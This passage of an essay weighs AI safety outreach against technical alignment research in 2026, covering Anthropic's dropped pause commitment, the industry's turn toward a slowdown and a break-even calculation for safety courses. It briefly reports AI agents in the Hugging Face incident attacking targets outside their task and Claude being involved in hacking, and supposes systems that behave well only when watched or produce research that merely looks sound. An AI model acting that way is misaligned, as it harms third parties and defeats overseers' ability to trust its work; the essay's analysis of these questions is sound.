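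In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who, speaking to TIME, asked what sense there was in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

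Elsewhere Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests had turned out less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for a single company to implement, and governments had moved slowly. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

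Anthropic's old promise had always been weaker than it sounded. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and a later one let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But people had relied on the promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post by Karnofsky, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what.

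Anthropic had already dropped an earlier promise. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. If responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei says, some people probably joined Anthropic partly because of promises it has since dropped.

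Some people outside the company defended the change. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, then decided that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gave Anthropic credit for honesty, but concluded that it had basically given up on hard commitments. The table lists this change with Anthropic's other main commitments of 2026.

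| Commitment | What happened in 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Already in place, so keeping them required little change |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped in February | Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it falls behind rivals who have all shown strong safety |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | Became a recommendation for the whole industry in February | Anthropic no longer promises to do it alone |
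| Public reports on risk every three to six months | Added in February | Anthropic writes them, and must seek outside review only in narrow cases |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Added in September | Access has fallen short of the promise, Mowshowitz says |
| Wait before using a new model to improve the next one | Added in November | 14 days, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 |

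Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. OpenAI adopted the proposal for outside evaluators too, and said in September that it had slowed some development and paused some training. But it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August.

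In October Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by its AI, Claude, on a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retracted that explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, prints Amodei's full reply, which lists choices that cost the company money. Anthropic held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it built defences against cyberattacks, and its biology filters are so strict that competitors advertise looser ones. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better, including the letter.

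Such costly choices are the best evidence that belief affects conduct, because a company that cared only about profit would be less likely to make them. Some may pay off commercially, for example by attracting customers who want a careful supplier, but a company seems unlikely to accept complaints from biologists and lost sales just for publicity. Anthropic seems to behave differently because of what its staff believe, but it has stayed in the AI race.

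### What changed the companies' minds

The February decision and the September essay point in opposite directions, though they came only seven months apart and the staff's basic beliefs can't have changed much in between. Competition explains the February decision well, since Anthropic itself gave that reason. Public pressure was too weak to prevent the decision. The policy had depended on governments eventually turning it into law, and Karnofsky wrote that political support for slowing AI had fallen far short of his hopes.

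One commenter thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the lack of public support for a pause, because Amodei had dismissed a pause in his earlier writing. A company that tells the public a pause is impossible can't fairly cite the lack of public support as a reason not to pause. Outreach could in principle build that support, which is a better argument for campaigning than the claim that it will stir the consciences of people who are already troubled.

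The main change by September was in how the models behaved. Amodei says he was convinced because AI had started to advance much faster by helping to build better AI, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

His essay appeared four days after Coxon's posts, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly backed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the whole shift within nine hours. But the executives had been moving toward this position for months before Coxon's posts. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause, according to *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve* (Babu, 2026). In late July Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI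 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Coxon's posts may have decided the week in which the executives spoke, and perhaps how strongly.

Colleagues probably had more influence than the public. Altman said pacing had been a main subject of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, and more than a thousand people in the industry had signed the July statement. But much of the staff's alarm came from the same incidents that alarmed Amodei, so it is hard to count as a separate cause.

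Earlier outreach may partly explain how they interpreted those incidents. Amodei treated the attack on Hugging Face as a small version of a catastrophe, though it did little economic damage and few people in Engagious's focus groups had noticed it. Someone who had been familiar with the argument for AI risk for a decade would be quicker to see it that way. But he also knew far more about what the next models could do, so he might have reached the same view without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Comparing him with executives who know as much but never took the argument seriously would help separate the effect of outreach from the effect of that knowledge.

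A less flattering explanation is that slowing down suited the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked for a slowdown and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company would like a slowdown that preserved its lead. Its rivals might also welcome a rule that stopped it from pulling further ahead, so their agreement isn't strong evidence of fear either. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, which is sound whether or not the executives were afraid. Amodei now agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

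The July signatories had turned to the government for the same reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one answer on the day of Coxon's posts, when he said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic's staff make the same argument about OpenAI.

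## Outreach or technical alignment work

Someone who teaches a course or makes videos about AI risk could instead do technical alignment work, the research and engineering aimed at solving alignment, or pay somebody else to do it. Some people in the field think this makes most outreach a poor use of effort. They argue that people will survive advanced AI only if someone solves alignment, and that very few people can work on it, so their time is valuable. Other arguments are that companies will gladly adopt a solution because unsafe AI is bad for business, that campaigners can't outspend the AI industry, and that more outreach adds little because the public is already worried. Hardly anyone defends all of these claims together, but each has some merit.

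### Can research succeed in time?

Most campaigners accept that AI more capable than people will be safe only if somebody solves alignment. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told American senators in 2023 that human extinction was the most likely result of building such AI before then. He thought alignment could be solved in principle, but that it might take several generations of research. MIRI now does mostly outreach and policy, because Bourgon doesn't expect the research to finish in time.

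A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 strategy update was more hopeful, and thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades searching for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The reader therefore worried that a general push towards policy work would discourage people from developing their own ideas.

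The example is a good reason not to treat past failure as proof that the problem is too hard, though other famous problems have taken centuries. It is also a reason to want more time. If the field has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year, its chance over five years is about 23%. If doubling the number of original researchers doubled the annual chance to 10%, the five-year chance would rise to 41%. Keeping the field as it is and delaying superintelligence by another five years would raise the total chance to 40%. On these numbers, the choice for someone who could help with either depends on whether it is easier to double the number of original researchers or to gain five years.

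Even Anthropic, which does a lot of alignment research, called in June for an option to slow or pause AI development, which would let alignment research "keep up" (quoted in MIRI's newsletter *Announcing*, 2026). But Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause on its own, so the extra time would have to come from an agreement or a law. Public pressure is one way to get either. *Reshaping the AI Industry* suggests that persuading the few researchers, companies and governments that matter most would take less effort, and argues that "every day we buy is a day we might solve alignment".

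### Would companies use a solution?

Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees alignment as an engineering problem and expects AI companies to solve it, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*. Mowshowitz adds that Huang would become a safety hawk if they couldn't, because he is used to chips, which have to be safe and work every time. Huang's view gets some support from OpenAI, which cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the reason was alignment failures.

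But a company has the strongest commercial reason to fix the faults that its customers notice. A system that behaves well whenever people are watching would pass its tests and sell, whatever its goals. Making a system safe can also take extra money or time, or reduce its performance, which researchers call the alignment tax. Suppose a method makes a model reliably safe but delays its launch by three months. A company with a comfortable lead might accept the delay, while one that expected a rival to launch next month probably wouldn't.

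Coxon's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI was of this kind. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Fortune (2026) reports Coxon's view that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. If that is right, a solution also needs rules that impose the tax on every company, unless the tax is so small that no company minds it. Campaigners can work on the rules, and researchers can work on reducing the tax.

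Biologists face a similar problem with dangerous viruses. Somebody has to design laboratories that can contain them, and somebody else has to make sure that people use those laboratories. Better designs don't help much if a research group does the same experiments in an ordinary lab, but they are still needed.

### Money and attention

Campaigners can't outspend the AI industry. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, while Anthropic alone has deals for $500 billion of computing power. Nearly all of the industry's money goes on building AI and very little on lobbying, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than campaigners have.

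Political scientists cited by Trippenbach and colleagues argue that money matters most when voters aren't paying attention. Campaigners can therefore compete by making voters care. They can also sometimes reach a politician cheaply, though one politician can't pass a law. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Representative Greg Casar came to believe in existential risk directly from reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He did so before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, which helped him react to both. MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, but the whole organisation spent only about $7 million that year.

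The public became much more aware of AI risk, and more worried about it, during 2026. In February Alfour, of ControlAI, argued that most members of the public and policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that campaigners were concentrating on how to persuade people when they mostly needed to inform them. By the autumn, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from the pollster David Shor, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

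So the critics are right that a campaign that only tells Americans there is a danger would now add little. Raising AI from 22nd place could still matter a great deal. Wilson says AI safety has public support "but it isn't a priority". However, the rise in Shor's figures came with dramatic news, and there is little evidence that courses or videos can produce such a rise.

The essay *The Social Alignment Problem* argues that people in the field gave up on the public before making a serious effort. It suggests that if AI safety became as fashionable as climate change, good laws would become likely and AI companies would struggle to hire. Climate change is an awkward model because decades of campaigning haven't made it a priority for American voters. But governments still passed climate laws and paid for clean energy during that time, so a cause can apparently achieve something without being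 a top concern for voters.

### Whose hours does outreach take?

Outreach would greatly reduce technical safety research if it used up the time of the 600 researchers whom McAleese counted, but most people who do outreach were never going to do alignment research. The Frame fellow who used to post about books is one example. When MIRI started hiring communicators, it wanted excellent writers who stick to valid arguments and share its view of AI, but few people had all three qualities. MIRI came to think that explaining AI risk to a good writer is easier than teaching someone who understands AI risk to write well. One reader of the strategy update observed that outreach may need very different skills from research.

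Some of the most effective advocates, though, are researchers. Hinton and Bengio added authority to the 2023 statement on extinction because of their scientific work. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it already had too little of Yudkowsky's time and energy and was looking for another spokesperson. Its president, chief executive and governance researchers hold most of its meetings with policymakers.

Those meetings may still be worth the time. A magazine interview that Mowshowitz quotes describes a day in Washington in September 2026 when Soares had arranged to see one representative and at least six turned up, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Someone who can answer follow-up questions about the technology is far more useful in such a meeting than a professional campaigner. A day in Washington takes less than half a percent of a researcher's working year. Full-time outreach would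 leave no time for research, and a researcher's tenth television interview probably adds much less than the first.

### How MIRI and others chose

MIRI's change of strategy is the most striking case, because it was the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. From 2013 its researchers studied the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 they began a new programme that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation began cutting alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to governance research and raising awareness in 2023.

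In January 2024, Bourgon announced that MIRI would now put policy and communications first, while continuing some research. One main reason was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anybody would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The other was that it had become more hopeful about the public and politicians. Yudkowsky's article in Time was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and many readers with no background in AI responded sensibly. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the new aim as agreements between governments to stop the most advanced AI development "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward.

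MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold a more unusual view, that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't try to solve alignment and should first find ways to make people smart enough to solve it.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart thought that MIRI was better at research than at communications, at least beyond the short term, and should hire more people to run experiments. Thiergart believed the world lacked strong technical evidence for regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, and expected more from influencing companies than from winning substantial regulation within one to three years. The doubt about quick regulation has held up, at least in Washington. The safety accord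 that the White House got technology leaders to sign in autumn 2026 was only "morally binding", according to Mowshowitz.

Another commenter on the announcement saw a risk to MIRI's reputation. If MIRI kept saying that alignment is very hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, real or not, people might stop believing its other warnings. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI should say what it believes and accept the consequences. The staff member also admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment were likely to be solved in time. The two sides disagree about how likely that is, so evidence about alignment would do more to settle the dispute than evidence about outreach.

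MIRI's switch from technical research to public outreach is weak evidence about what others should do, because MIRI gave up so little. Its leaders had lost faith in their own research two years before the switch, and MIRI now writes on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". A group whose experiments are going well would lose much more by switching.

By late 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million going to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research, mostly on governance. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment work. It hoped to hire someone to find out which arguments work, so it was spending millions on outreach without yet knowing much about which ones do. MIRI has also become less strict about its message.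 In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, hoping to interest people who don't yet worry about the long-term danger.

*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant, toward a goal of $6 million. Of about 350 donors, 195 were new. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The gifts show that some wealthy people agree with MIRI's change of strategy, but not that it works.

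Other leaders of the field have moved in the same direction. In a survey in February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential risks, 58 of them each picked up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and relations between America and China were among the most popular choices. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. But the organisers chose whom to invite, and the question was about extra resources, so a respondent could think that technical research matters most but already has enough resources.

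### A break-even calculation

The remaining reply is that outreach produces researchers, whose work may make up for the hours it takes. No programme has published all the numbers needed to check this, but the calculation is simple. Suppose that 100 people finish a course on AI safety and five of them go into alignment research. If 30% of those five would not have done so without the course, it adds 1.5 researchers on average. If each stays for three years and does work worth half as much as an experienced researcher's, the course adds the equivalent of 2.25 years of an experienced researcher's work.

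100 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.25 research years

This is a simple version of the quality-adjusted research year. If running the course took two years of staff time, it produced about 1.1 research years for each year spent, a slight net gain even if the staff would otherwise have been experienced researchers. The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| What changes | Research years per staff-year |
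|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| 10% of the recruits came because of the course | 0.38 |
| 50% did | 1.88 |
| Each recruit takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time | 0.90 |
| Each year of a recruit's work counts 20% less than the year before | 0.92 |
| Recruits have only one useful year | 0.38 |
| The staff's own research would have been half as good | 2.25 |

Doubling any input to the formula doubles the result, so the share of recruits who came because of the course matters most, as it is the least certain input. A course can count its staff and find out where its graduates work, but Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published the comparison needed to estimate this share. The course breaks even if the share is about 27%, and the true figure could easily be higher or lower.

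The work staff would otherwise have done matters nearly as much. For a teacher who would have been half as good at research, teaching is worthwhile if only 13% of the recruits came because of the course. A teacher who couldn't have done research at all costs the field only a salary, so the comparison is with other uses of that money.

A successful video needs to achieve much less to justify its cost. 80,000 Hours spent about $154,000 on its AI 2027 video, which would have paid for about 0.8 research years if an experienced researcher costs $200,000 a year. A recruit like those in the example adds 1.5 research years, so the video would break even with about one extra researcher for every 17 million views. A survey of viewers could not detect so small an effect. But the recruit has to add to the total number of researchers rather than take someone else's place on a fellowship.

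The calculation also leaves out policy, which may be the larger benefit. With 600 technical researchers, delaying superintelligence by a year would give the field about 600 more researcher-years. MIRI's seven communications staff would therefore have to raise the chance of such a delay by about 1.2 percentage points (7 / 600) for a year of their work to be worth as much as a year of research by seven experienced people. Supporters of outreach will think this is easily achieved and critics will think it very optimistic, and no poll or experiment could settle the disagreement, because the effect is so small and depends on what a few governments do.

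Harms are missing too, and they could outweigh everything else. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht judges a popular movement "quite likely to do more harm than good". Earlier warnings may have helped start the race between AI companies, and a campaign could divide the political parties or give newcomers a bad first impression. A movement may also attract people whom its leaders can't control. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. The group condemned violence.

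Some researchers fear that campaigners who want to stop AI will come to see alignment research as cover for the companies and oppose it, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Talented people might then avoid the research. A campaign with a 1% chance of delaying superintelligence by a year and a 1% chance of bringing it a year closer would have an expected delay of zero, however many people it reached.

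### When AI does more of the research

These numbers are based on people doing the research, which is becoming less true. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve. Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI briefed the press on another mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. AI companies also use AI to help build their next models. In November Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

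If that is roughly right, training beginners looks much worse. Someone who takes a course in December 2026, spends months applying for fellowships and starts research in late 2027 may have little time left to be useful. With one useful year instead of three, the example course's output falls to 0.38 research years per staff-year. AI may also take over the simpler tasks that beginners usually learn on.

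Experienced researchers may become more valuable in the meantime, because each can direct many AI systems and judge what they produce. If AI triples the output of both experienced researchers and recruits, the break-even point does not change. If it triples only the output of experienced researchers, a course they teach has to produce three times as much to be worth their time.

Much depends on whether people can trust alignment research done by AI. No one can check that a system is aligned the way a mathematician can check a proof, and a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to produce research that only looked good. In memos for the 2026 summit on existential risks, some attendees treated automated alignment research as a real strategy, while others doubted that it was more than building superintelligence and hoping.

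Campaigning for a slowdown can make sense whether or not one trusts AI to do alignment research. Someone who trusts it should want a delay just after AI becomes able to do the research, when each extra year would produce far more of it than a year does now. Someone who doesn't should want the delay before companies start to rely on AI for this research. Either way, governments need to be able to slow development before the delay is needed. But someone who thinks that alignment research will keep up without a slowdown, and that a slowdown would mostly help a less careful rival, has good reason to keep doing technical work.

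AI can also do some of the work of outreach. In experiments it has persuaded people better than human experts, and it can draft an FAQ in minutes. It can't yet replace a constituent who visits a representative's office, or a researcher who gives up a job to speak publicly. If AI makes writing and persuading easy, outreach will depend more on people whom audiences already trust and less on additional writers.

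### Who should do which

People who have done good research and have ideas that nobody else is pursuing should nearly always stay in research. They can still spend a few days a year talking to lawmakers or journalists, especially if they work at an AI company or have won well-known prizes. The case for leaving research is strongest for people who no longer believe in their own projects and don't see better ones, as was true of MIRI's leaders by 2020.

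Someone who explains things well but would be an average researcher will probably do more good in outreach, particularly with an audience that other campaigners don't reach. Speaking to Janet Oganah's followers in East Africa is a better use of a skilled communicator's time than starting another channel for people who already read about AI. Writers can easily test whether they have the skill by asking strangers to read their explanation and restate the argument.

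For people starting out in late 2026, the choice between outreach and technical work depends more than it used to on how soon they expect superintelligence. A student who expects it in 15 years can reasonably spend three years learning to do research, while one who expects it in two would do better to use the skills and connections they already have. Mid-career lawyers, civil servants and managers can often do more in their current jobs, or in policy work, than as beginners in technical research.

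The choice also depends on how hard alignment is. Those who think it is nearly impossible in the time available should favour outreach and policy, as MIRI does. Those who think it is hard but achievable have good reason to favour research, unless they are much better at something else. Those who think it will be fairly easy should worry mainly about whether companies will use the solution, which gives them a reason to work on laws and public pressure even though research is going well.

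Unlike people choosing a career, funders can support both outreach and technical research. They can look for whatever is in short supply, so more advertising for fellowships that are already full would make little sense. Research grants make the most sense when an experienced researcher has time to supervise and good applicants lack funding. Outreach grants make more sense when a group can name the people it wants to act, explain what they could do, and compare them with similar people it didn't reach.

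Lawmakers who had been hard to reach for years wanted meetings within days of Coxon's resignation. A group can't hire and train people that quickly, so some outreach funding has to go to keeping good speakers available during the months when lawmakers aren't asking for meetings.
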